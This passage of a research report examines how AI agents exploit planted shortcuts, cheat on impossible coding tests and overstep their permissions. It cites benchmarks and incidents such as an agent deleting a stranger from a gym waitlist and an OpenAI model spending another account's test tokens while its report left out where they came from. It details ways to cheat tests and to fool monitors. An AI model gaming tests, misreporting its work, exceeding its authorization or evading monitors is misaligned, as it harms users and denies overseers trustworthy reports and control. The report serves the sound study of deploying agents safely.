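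The testbed in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) comes close to allowing this comparison. It uses text-based games such as Wordle and sudoku, and gives the agent a small file system with the same eight commands every time. The file system contains planted shortcuts, such as a file with the solution. A program records whenever the agent uses one, so nobody has to interpret its behavior afterwards. The testbed has six levels of difficulty for finding the solution. At the easiest, the instructions give the file's location. At the hardest, the file is encrypted, and the key is in another directory among many decoys.

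Roth and colleagues report that models used harder shortcuts less often. This suggests that finding the shortcut matters, but a well-hidden or encrypted file also looks more private, which could discourage a model that had found it. Comparing weak and strong models at each difficulty level would separate these explanations. If the two use the shortcut at similar rates when both know where the file is, and the gap grows as the file becomes harder to find, the strong model's advantage is in finding the file.

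Their main comparison of twelve models used an easy level, with the solution one folder down. The results again look like differences in willingness. When a solution file was available, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and o3 won almost the same share of games without cheating, 73% and 74%, but Sonnet 4.6 opened the file in 1.8% of its runs and o3 in 29.1%. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, never opened it, although the larger model won 60% of its games without cheating and the smaller one 34%.

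In another experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Three of the five models that Roth and colleagues tested used the planted solution file, though often only after several games. After that, they almost always used it again. The agents seem to have discovered the file and then exploited it, but they may instead have noticed it early and become willing to open it only after losing a few games. Telling some agents where the file is before the first game would help to decide between these explanations.

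Researchers publish the tricks that models have used, and a newer model may have read about them in its training data. It could then use a route that an older model missed, even if it plans no better. Testing on new tasks would reduce this problem. So would comparing one model at two levels of reasoning effort, because its training stays the same. AuthorizationBench made this comparison, but with routes that were already in plain view.

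Planted shortcuts, however well they are hidden, also test only for routes the designers already know. Discoveries that surprise the designers appear only in open-ended work, and somebody has to notice them. In 2025, METR looked for them by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On the RE-Bench runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each method caught exploits that the other had missed. METR now adds that if future models show much less misbehavior, they may have learned to evade detection. In such a test, a strong model that found a route and hid its use would look the same as a weak model that never found it.

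## Tests that changed an agent's permissions and kept the model

When a model never takes a shortcut, it may have missed the shortcut or declined it, and comparing it with another model seldom shows which. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping the same model and changing its permissions. If a failure stops when they remove one permission, the failure depended on that permission, whatever the model knew. They can also measure how much the restriction reduces the legitimate work the model completes.

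### Coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. They adapted the tasks from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains programming puzzles, and SWE-bench contains bugs in real open-source software, whose fixes may involve several files. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in one of two ways. A *one-off* change replaces a single expected answer with a wrong one, such as 3 where the correct result is 2. A *conflicting* change adds a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so the program would have to give two different results for the same input.

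Zhong and colleagues checked that the SWE-bench tasks had become impossible by running the altered tests on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired code. They dropped any task where either passed, which left 349 tasks of each type. They could not check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for those puzzles.

The agents had instructions to follow the written specification, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to modify the tests. An agent that follows these instructions fails every task, so an agent's pass rate is its cheating rate. The tests serve as the proxy reward and the specification as the true reward.

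All eight models in the study came out between February and August 2025, so even the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year old. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%, while GPT-4.1 produced only 13 cheating transcripts in two sets of runs. Cheating was rarer on the puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

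Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but this did not hold among Anthropic's models: Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, whereas Thaman found more shortcuts on harder tasks. Thaman's tasks had honest solutions, which became harder to reach as difficulty increased. An impossible task has no honest solution, so difficulty can only make cheating harder, because an agent may have to understand the code fairly well before it can fake a result.

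### Open, read-only and hidden tests

In these runs the agents could read and edit the tests, as programmers usually can. Zhong and colleagues then tried two restrictions on the SWE-bench tasks.

| Access to the tests | Cheating | Honest performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Open (read and edit) | 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3 on conflicting tasks | The standard for comparison |
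| Read-only | Lower, especially for models that cheat by editing tests | Restored, compared with hidden tests |
| Hidden | Near zero | Worse |

The read-only version undid any changes to the tests before scoring, so editing them could no longer raise the score. An agent could still cheat in three other ways. It could write code that recognizes a particular test and returns the expected answer, count the calls to a function so that the same input gives a different result the second time, or change how the code decides that two values are equal. GPT-5 did the last of these in Django, a web framework, by creating an error code that counts as equal to any string, which satisfied two contradictory tests at once.

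When Anthropic's models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods more than 14% of the time, so at least 42% of their cheating did not involve editing the tests. The read-only restriction worked particularly well on Opus 4.1, so a company that had tested it only on that model would have overestimated how well it worked on GPT-5.

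Hiding the tests makes all four methods nearly useless, since an agent can't cater to a test it has not seen. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the few remaining passes to solutions general enough to handle unexpected tests. With the tests hidden, the agents solved fewer of the original tasks, presumably because an honest programmer can learn from tests what the software should do.

A deployer could instead leave the tests accessible and monitor for cheating, but this is less dependable. Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Opus 4.1 made Django prefer an outdated option name, as the altered test required, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

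### More attempts, more tools and a way out

The agents normally had up to ten attempts at each task and got a report on the failed tests after each attempt. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

On SWE-bench, both honest performance and cheating rose when agents that could only run shell commands were also given tools for running Python, editing text and thinking. A shell can already edit files and run Python, so the added tools probably made existing strategies easier to find or carry out without making new ones possible. On the puzzles, the agent had no tools in the basic setup. Most models cheated more once they had tools, even where their honest performance fell, although the fuller setup also allowed 25 turns instead of 10.

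One new action made cheating less common for GPT-5 and o3, even though every method of cheating was still possible. In the standard runs, an agent had to keep submitting until it ran out of turns, even though its instructions were to stop if it found a flawed test. Zhong and colleagues then let agents flag the task for a human, which ended the run. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in honest performance. Opus 4.1 changed much less. The researchers also explicitly instructed the agents to use the new option, which may account for part of the effect.

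Rewording the prompt, which takes away no actions, had effects that varied by model and task. On the conflicting puzzles, the strictest of four prompts cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change cut GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

### Agents that do more than the user asked

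An agent can also finish its task and do damage that no test detects. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 500 harmless requests to agents that had access to a shell, files and the network. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the study deleted the credentials.

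Qu and colleagues built the requests from 101 expert-written scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach described in security standards or incident reports. They varied each scenario's wording, files, distractions, traps and hints about what the user had authorized. A program then checked that an agent could finish the task without triggering a trap, and that a scripted careful agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. The program rejected five of the 505 candidates, all duplicates, so the comparison of careful and reckless agents excluded none.

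An action counts as out of scope if the user did not authorize it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as a folder of access keys. Stated intentions that the agent doesn't carry out do not count. Fixed rules were used to judge every run. In a sample of 50 runs, the rules flagged 25, while two human reviewers flagged 15 and 19, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

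As in *ImpossibleBench*, wording affected how often models overstepped. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of 76 scenarios, which differed only in whether they included a statement of what the user had authorized. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removing that statement raised the rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the 500 main scenarios, where many other features varied, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no hint about limits and 11.8% of those with an explicit hint.

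The study also ran the same three models inside four products, which keeps the model fixed and changes the software around it.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

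OpenHands overstepped least with every model and still completed the most tasks. Qu and colleagues credit its practice of asking before it continues, in contrast to the permissive settings of the other three products. Their setup does not support this explanation, because they switched off interactive confirmation in OpenHands, as they did in Claude Code and Codex CLI. The experiment therefore did not compare agents with and without a working permission gate. The products also differ in their built-in instructions and tools, and OpenHands had twice as long to finish. In one run with GLM-4.6, OpenHands deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete" without asking anyone.

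The highest rate in the table is doubtful too. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the published safety score implies that about 44 of 500 runs triggered one of the most serious traps, but the same row lists only 14. The other two models also overstepped much less in OpenHands than in Claude Code, so the product probably makes a difference, as it did to a smaller extent in AuthorizationBench. But a deployer can't tell from these figures how much a prompt for human approval would help.

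In one run, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 produced a specification failure. The user asked it to make a failing admin page test pass, and the agent rewrote the login check so that it let everyone in. It then reported that it had found and fixed the root cause. The agent needed only permission to edit the code. A gate protecting the login check would have blocked this edit, but it would also have blocked a legitimate fix to the same file.

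*SNARE* (2026), a benchmark that builds on this work, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks across four agents and five models. It searches for scenarios that bring out the behaviour, so the higher figure does not mean that agents have become worse.

### Giving a fixed model a new tool

Other experiments change which tools the model has. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared models with and without a tool for making bank transfers. The rules allowed at most $1,000 per transaction and forbade splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two open models that were already old by 2026, received the same requests and rules in both conditions. Without the tool, Llama never recommended breaking the rules. With it, Llama attempted or made forbidden transfers in 63% of plain requests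 and in 85% of requests that described the payment as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%.

A model with no transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so part of this result was certain in advance. The difference between what Llama wrote and what it did is more informative. In one example, it refused in writing to move $2,000 because of the limit, but when it had the transfer tool, it moved $1,000 twice. A gate that checks only the size of each transfer would have let both through.

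Yu and colleagues also ran a version that blocked forbidden transfers. On requests that involved arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the environment blocked them, and completed one in 41% of cases when it did not. They conclude that blocking can hide how often an agent tries to break a rule. That is reasonable, but the gap between the two rates is hard to interpret. The model saw the same information in both versions before its first transfer, and they had removed random variation from its output, so its first transfer should have been the same. Yet in the $2,000 example it split the payment in one version and attempted the full sum in the other.

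Giving an agent more tools does not steadily increase misuse. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept users' requests fixed and varied the number of tools from 4 to 48. The tools gave access to private data in areas such as banking and healthcare. For example, an agent needs one call to answer "check my balance", but it may also fetch the customer's transaction history. On average, the seven models called 1.97 times as many tools as necessary when they had 24 tools and 2.00 times as many when they had 36. The ratio barely rose, probably because most additional tools have little to do with a given request.

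The team also put a list of permitted tools in the prompt, without enforcing it. When the list named exactly the tools a request needed, models stopped making excess calls and still made 95% of the necessary ones. When the list included a few extra tools, models used them roughly in proportion to their number. To write an exact list, a deployer would have to know in advance what each request requires. Human reviewers considered 71% of the excess calls unwanted, though few of these calls are specification failures in the usual sense, because the agent gained nothing from them.

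An unnecessary tool can even make a model do less. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), some models apparently treated a narrow tool as a limit on which questions they were allowed to answer, and a short explanation in the prompt restored most of the lost answers. A new action can therefore reduce the number of strategies a system finds, as in the invented example of the random planner with a fourth call.

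Permission for a whole tool may also be too broad. *ToolFence* (2026) tests a system that authorizes an agent's tool calls, including during attacks by outsiders on an agent that uses Llama 3.3 70B. The attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time when the system checked only the tool and its type of effect, and 5.1% when it also checked sensitive details of each call. The stricter version did almost as much useful work (44.3% against 45.0%). But when the system could not grant more permissions during a task, useful work fell to 35.8% and the attacks succeeded about as often as before. These checks look for details that an attacker has supplied, so they might not catch an agent that devises a bad strategy itself.

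### The same access with newer models

Newer evidence on coding agents comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports how models from 2026 performed with and without access to the answers. Benchmarks like SWE-bench use bugs that somebody has already fixed, so the fix may be on the public web or in the project's recorded history. In a stricter setup, Cursor removed the history before the agent started and blocked the internet, except for approved sites that supply software packages.

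On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of this kind, Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning effort solved 87.1% of the tasks in the ordinary setup and 73.0% in the stricter one. Composer 2.5 solved 74.7% and 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 dropped by less than one point. Cursor also compared several effort settings on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The table gives the drop in percentage points when the agent lost access.

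| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |

This comes close to the experiment the simulator studies lacked, because it varies both permissions and planning ability. GPT-5.5 gained more from the access when it did more thinking, and Opus 4.8 gained most at its two highest settings. The pattern was uneven, since Opus 4.8 lost more at low effort than at high. Jain also notes that the number of attempts to find the answer rose when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

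A drop in the score is only a rough measure of misuse. Some of it may come from losing honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation. The drop also misses cases where an agent looked up an answer it could have worked out. Another model reviewed 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known repair. Those runs account for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14.1 points when the answers were closed off. Opus 4.8 therefore seems able to solve about three quarters of those problems without looking up the repair. Cursor has a commercial interest in how people rank coding models, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more believable.

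A permission that one model did not misuse may not be safe to give another. Access to the web and the project history barely changed Opus 4.6's score, so a tester who tried only that model might have left both open. The same access raised Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points.

Closing these two routes removes them from the set of actions an agent can execute, so the change will remain useful with later models. But testing the stricter setup on today's models can't show that the remaining access is safe for the next one. For example, the agent can still download software packages, and a package site might offer a later release of the same project with the bug already fixed. Jain reports no such case, and the list of approved sites may rule it out. But one agent in the original setup failed to reproduce a bug in jq, a small data-processing program, because the test machine had a newer copy. The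 agent concluded that the bug had already been fixed and searched for the fix.

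## What agents in real use have done with the permissions they had

In those tests, the researchers chose an agent's permissions and removed some to see what would change. Companies and private users grant permissions to get work done. Since late 2024 they have granted many more, often very broad ones, and several incidents in 2026 show how agents used them.

### The growth that deployers choose

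In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools that developers published for AI agents from November 2024 through February 2026. Stein works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The tools all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to other software. Developers bundle these tools into *servers*, so a person who wants an agent to manage a calendar installs a calendar server with all its tools. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment.

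Only 36% of the published tools are action tools, but they now account for most downloads.

| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools as a share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same, for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools as a share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Public servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
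| New servers that show signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

A *general-purpose* tool gives an agent open-ended access, such as control of a web browser or the ability to run any code it writes, while a narrow one might only transfer a particular cryptocurrency. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% involved the ability to act. A deployer can only grant or withdraw such a tool whole, as with a shell. Stein notes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk, whereas a browser can download either a file the user needs or a piece of malware. Claude Code lets users allow or block particular narrow tools but asks them to review potentially risky calls to general-purpose ones, and Stein expects such reviews to become arduous as these tools spread. The trend therefore adds new actions and also leaves more room for models to discover new uses of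 existing ones, because a deployer who grants a browser has already permitted whatever a future model works out how to do with it.

The shares measure what people installed rather than what their agents did. Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Each download counts once for every tool on the server, however often the agent uses them. Someone who installs a file server only to read documents therefore also adds to the count for editing them. This is a smaller problem here because that person's agent can now edit the documents. The sample is a bigger problem. It leaves out ready-made connectors inside chatbots and tools that companies keep private, and servers for software and IT work make up 90% of downloads, so the trend may mostly reflect what programmers were trying out. The rise in general-purpose tools is also less certain than the shift towards action,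 because human experts agreed with the language model's labels 81% of the time on the three types but only 72% of the time on generality.

In Stein's scheme, an agent's tools define its *action space*, while its model and memory determine how complex its goals can be. This is close to the division between granted actions and planning ability, and the census measures only the tools. Developers also released stronger models during those sixteen months, so many agents in use gained both new actions and planning ability. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

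The last row of the table raises the possibility that agents will extend their own permissions. So far, people decide whether to install the servers that AI systems help to write. But an agent that can run code could write itself a tool in the middle of a job, without anyone deciding whether to allow it. By the replay test, such a tool adds no new action, because the agent's code could already do whatever the tool does. A census of public tools would also miss it, and Stein concedes that this method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them.

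### A cancelled place on a gym's waiting list

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by Australia's ABC News, dated 10 August 2026, about a man named Andrew who asked an AI agent to book gym classes for him. Within minutes the agent told him it had found a way to book classes several weeks ahead, far beyond what the gym was supposed to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent answered that, while testing what it could do, it had cancelled the first person's place on the list.

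The cancellation would have moved Andrew up only one place, to third. He told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not. According to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*, the booking software checked users' permissions when they made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but apparently not when they cancelled. The agent could therefore remove another member but not put that member back, and the member would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue.

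Andrew had given the agent access to the gym's booking system. That access didn't change between the first booking and the cancellation, so the cancellation was a discovered use. Any agent with the same access could have repeated it, however poor its planning, because the software accepted the request from anyone. But the access was itself recent, and before Andrew gave the agent this job, it could do nothing involving the gym. The case combines a new grant with a discovery, like the helpdesk company that adopts a new model and new permissions on the same day, and nobody ran the comparisons that would separate their effects. An older model with the same access might never have tried the cancellation, or it might have tried it just as quickly.

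The software around the model may also have contributed. Andrew used OpenClaw, which works with whichever model the user connects. He had connected it to Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Qu and colleagues found large differences between agent products running the same model, so the incident is not evidence about Claude alone.

Reports of the case differ on whether the objective was at fault. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), described the removal as achieving what the user had asked for in a way that he had not intended or explicitly approved, which would make it a specification failure. In The Next Web's account, however, the agent had already cancelled the other member's place when Andrew asked about the waiting list. If that is right, the agent was exploring the system, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did when it read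 a private finance file, rather than trying to move him up, and the other member lost a place as a side effect. Adding "without removing anybody" to his question would then not have helped, because the agent had already acted.

Andrew could have prevented the cancellation by keeping the agent out of the booking system, but then it could not have booked classes, which was its purpose. A tool that could only reserve classes and join waiting lists in his name would have had much smaller drawbacks. He would have had to cancel his own bookings by hand, and somebody would have had to write the tool. Requiring his approval for every cancellation would have been less trouble still, provided that the request made clear whose place the agent was about to cancel. He had no particular reason to take any of these precautions, since he presumably assumed that the system let members cancel only their own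 places. The gym's software supplier could have prevented the problem by checking who owned a reservation before cancelling it, and honest members would not have noticed the difference.

The story depends largely on Andrew's account and the messages he showed the ABC. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* points out that he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. That gives him some reason to want a striking story, though this one does little to promote such products. The ABC's report didn't name the gym or the software supplier, so outsiders can't easily check the details.

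### Test tokens from somebody else's account

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the gym case alongside dozens of breaches in which agents improvised ways to reach objectives that people had set. In one of these breaches, at OpenAI, investigators could follow the agent's steps because they had the model's written reasoning.

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family. The model had to update the calculator and database of a cryptocurrency trading prototype and "replace placeholder contract addresses with working deployments on Sepolia", according to the assignment quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. Sepolia is a test version of Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs small programs called *smart contracts*. Publishing a contract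 on Ethereum costs a fee in its own currency, but on Sepolia developers pay with tokens that have no value outside the test network. The model could publish compatible contracts if it found no existing ones, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. But OpenAI had given it no wallet with tokens in it and no permission to spend from accounts it found by itself, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

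The model had permission to publish contracts but no tokens for the fees. It first tried an acceptable source, websites called *faucets* that hand out test tokens, but could not get any there, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. It then looked for accounts it could get into. After checking the balances of 362 addresses, it found one with enough tokens, used them for the fees and finished the task. Its final report omitted where the tokens had come from.

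The model's permissions did not change during the run. It could write and run code, reach the live network and publish contracts. OpenAI had not given it permission to spend that account's tokens, but the account's key was public, so anybody with a connection could have spent them. This resembles the refund code that an employee pasted into an old ticket. The payment counts as a discovered use under the replay test, because a weaker model with the same connection could have made it if somebody had told it how.

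The reasoning log also shows that the model thought about its shortcut, whereas comparisons between finished models can rarely establish whether a model considered a shortcut it took or avoided. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model considered whether it had permission, then decided that the payment was acceptable because the key was public and the tokens had no real value. The failure required both the ability to find the account and the willingness to use it. A model that was worse at searching would probably have stopped at the faucets, and a more restrained one could have found the account, left it alone and reported that it lacked funds. The model turned to other people's accounts only after the ordinary supply of tokens had failed, which also fits Thaman's results on harder tasks.

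OpenAI has since added safeguards against live internet access in cases like this one, and monitoring meant to alert its security staff if a model gets access anyway. Without a connection, the model could not have spent anybody's tokens, but it also could not have completed the assignment as written, because Sepolia is a public network. The designers of such a task would have to put a private copy of the network inside the sandbox or accept unpublished contracts.

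They could also have given the model permission to use a wallet with a few test tokens, which would have cost almost nothing and removed its reason to look for somebody else's. Adding an action also helped in experiments by Zhong and colleagues, where GPT-5 cheated far less once it could flag a flawed task for a human. But a wallet solves only this shortage. If a later task lacked a password or a paid subscription, a connected model could go looking for that too, whereas removing the connection covers all these cases.

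The direct harm was tiny, because the tokens somebody lost can't buy anything. The incident matters more because the model was in training. If a program scored the run only by whether the contracts worked, it would have rewarded the payment along with the rest, and training would have made such payments more likely. OpenAI did not discover what had happened until 25 September, 91 days later. OpenAI was also not the first to report a much more serious incident that summer, in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that four days later OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

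### Tests with a live connection

Cutting the connection is not always an option, because some testers grant it on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute did so in 2026 when it ran agents on a *cyber range*, a practice network where people or AI systems try out attacks without harming anyone. The Institute specified which systems the agents were authorized to touch, but the connection let them reach others. OpenAI's account of such outside tests describes two cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol took steps that the Institute considered unsanctioned.

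In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol used someone else's access credential and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it tried to make part of its test environment reachable from the public internet. That attempt failed, OpenAI found no evidence that any outside system had made contact, and the setup disappeared when the test ended. In both, the model used unintended means to pursue the intended objective, which was to complete the exercise it had been given.

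The Institute supplied everything in these runs except the credential, which another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. As with the invented website that posts letters for anyone who fills in a form, a stranger had expanded what the agent could do without any deployer deciding to. This is also a practical example of Spera's point about agents that are safe separately. If agents from several laboratories work on the open internet, one agent's mistake can give another a new action, and a review of either agent's permissions would not reveal it.

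Withdrawing internet access would have prevented all of these actions, but the tests would have measured only what the models can do offline, which is less informative about an attacker whose agents have a connection. A list of approved sites, like the one Cursor used in its stricter coding setup, would keep part of the access. It would work less well here than for coding, because a coding agent mostly needs software packages, while the testers would have to predict which sites a realistic attack might legitimately involve.

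The Institute's runs and the test-token case are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent does something similar. Neither was a job for a customer, and developers often test models with safeguards switched off or with unusually persistent instructions.

### What counts of incidents can measure

Several groups have tried to count incidents in ordinary use. METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases so far in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. METR included only cases that it sought out and judged to be well enough documented, so the true number is at least 44. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many jobs agents completed in the same period.

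With funding from the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more widely by examining conversations with AI systems that users had shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports that the centre found nearly 700 incidents in which a system acted against its user's intentions or behaved covertly or deceptively. The number of credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period.

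The rise could mean that agents had become worse, but it could also reflect more agents, broader permissions, or more interest in such stories on X. In Stein's data, downloads of agent tools rose from 0.08 million in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If they grew at a steady rate, they rose about sevenfold every five months, faster than reported incidents did. Downloads are a crude measure of use, and the download and incident data cover periods that only partly overlap. Still, incidents per installed tool could have fallen while reports rose.

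The largest of these searches is *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which collected 163,487 posts written by 82,951 people between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI tools. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, were looking for *delegation failures*, in which an agent carries out a user's task in a way that departs from what the user expected. These include exceeding the requested scope, acting without approval and falsely claiming to have finished. They do not include general complaints or failures to solve a difficult problem. The researchers read posts by hand and used a language model to suggest categories they had missed, until they had 23. They then had the model label every post.

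It found at least one failure in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the total. That figure doesn't measure how often jobs go wrong, since people don't post about every job. It also varies widely by community. By the published totals, about 4.4% of posts in the community devoted to Claude described a failure, compared with about 1.2% in the community for people who run models on their own computers. The gap may come more from what the two groups like to discuss than from how their agents behave.

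The labelling adds uncertainty. In a check against human judgments, the language model was right about 95% of the time when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that people had found. The true share of missed failures could be higher, because the model had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts in the check, and only 25 were drawn at random.

Mittal and colleagues say they did not mean to estimate how common failures are. Reddit users are not typical users of AI agents, and people are more likely to write about an experience that was unusual, frustrating or damaging. This *self-selection* inflates the share of dramatic failures and hides routine ones. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, unprompted recall was also a poor guide to how often failures occurred. Participants recognized more failures once the researchers described concrete scenarios.

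The same study points to a bias in the opposite direction. Participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, and those who had never experienced a particular failure thought it was harder to notice than did those who had. Fewer participants reported exposure of sensitive information than any other failure, but some may have had data exposed without finding out. A discovered use is especially likely to go unnoticed the first time, because the user has no earlier example to compare it with. The count can therefore exaggerate how dramatic failures usually are and still miss many of the worst.

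The two kinds of growth are also hard to separate using any of these counts. METR scores incidents by overreach and deception, and Mittal and colleagues sort them by how the agent departed from the user's expectations. Neither scheme records whether the agent used a new permission or found a new use for an old one. Determining that would require the model's version, the list of tools and the dates when each changed. Andrew could have supplied most of that from memory, and he knew about the cancellation because the agent told him. A user who received only the final report from OpenAI's research model would have seen a finished task and had nothing to post.

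## Which kind of growth deployers can limit

A company that deploys an AI agent usually gets the model from somebody else, so it has little say in how well the agent plans, but it decides which tools, accounts and data the agent can use. Several frameworks for governing AI therefore focus on this access. That suits new actions, because somebody normally has to grant them. Whether it also helps against newly discovered uses of old ones depends on how narrowly the deployer can limit access and whether the agent can get around the limits. Researchers have tested some of the proposed measures, mostly in small experiments, and have only argued for others.

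### Frameworks that start from the agent's actions

Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of every decision that expands an AI system's affordances. Such decisions include connecting a system to the internet and publishing a model for anyone to download, which lets strangers give it whatever tools they like. They want more auditing when either affordances or absolute capabilities grow. They also propose audits of training plans, which could stop a developer from building a much larger system before anybody understands the smaller ones. A deployer has no training plan to review and sees only the finished upgrade.

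They also define a system's *reachable capabilities* as what it can do with its present affordances and any others it could obtain from its current situation. For example, a language model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator there. An audit limited to what a browser does directly would miss the calculator, or an account whose key somebody had left public, like the one OpenAI's research model used to pay its fees.

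In a later report from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason for starting with access. They are concerned with *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities could cause it, what smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. So Stix and colleagues propose that decision-makers work with three things they can already influence:

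- The *deployment context* is the use of the system together with the setting. An AI system that transcribes old military documents poses a different risk from one that helps to choose targets, although both work for the military.
- *Affordances* have the same meaning as in Sharkey and colleagues' framework.
- *Permissions* are the authorizations to use those affordances. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read it without having permission to post.

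For each affordance, Stix and colleagues would have the deployer ask whether the task needs it, consider every action it could enable, and allow for the chance that a future system will persuade its users to grant more. A deployer can judge whether the task needs a shell or a browser without listing everything it makes possible, which nobody can do. They also want deployers to repeat this assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, which would cover a model upgrade if the deployer recognizes it as a change in risk. They argue for the scheme but don't test it experimentally.

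In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *least privilege*, that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. One reason they gave was that fewer privileges leave fewer ways for programs to interact, which makes unintended uses less likely. The same reasoning applies to an agent's tool calls, since withdrawing one kind of call removes every sequence of calls that depends on it.

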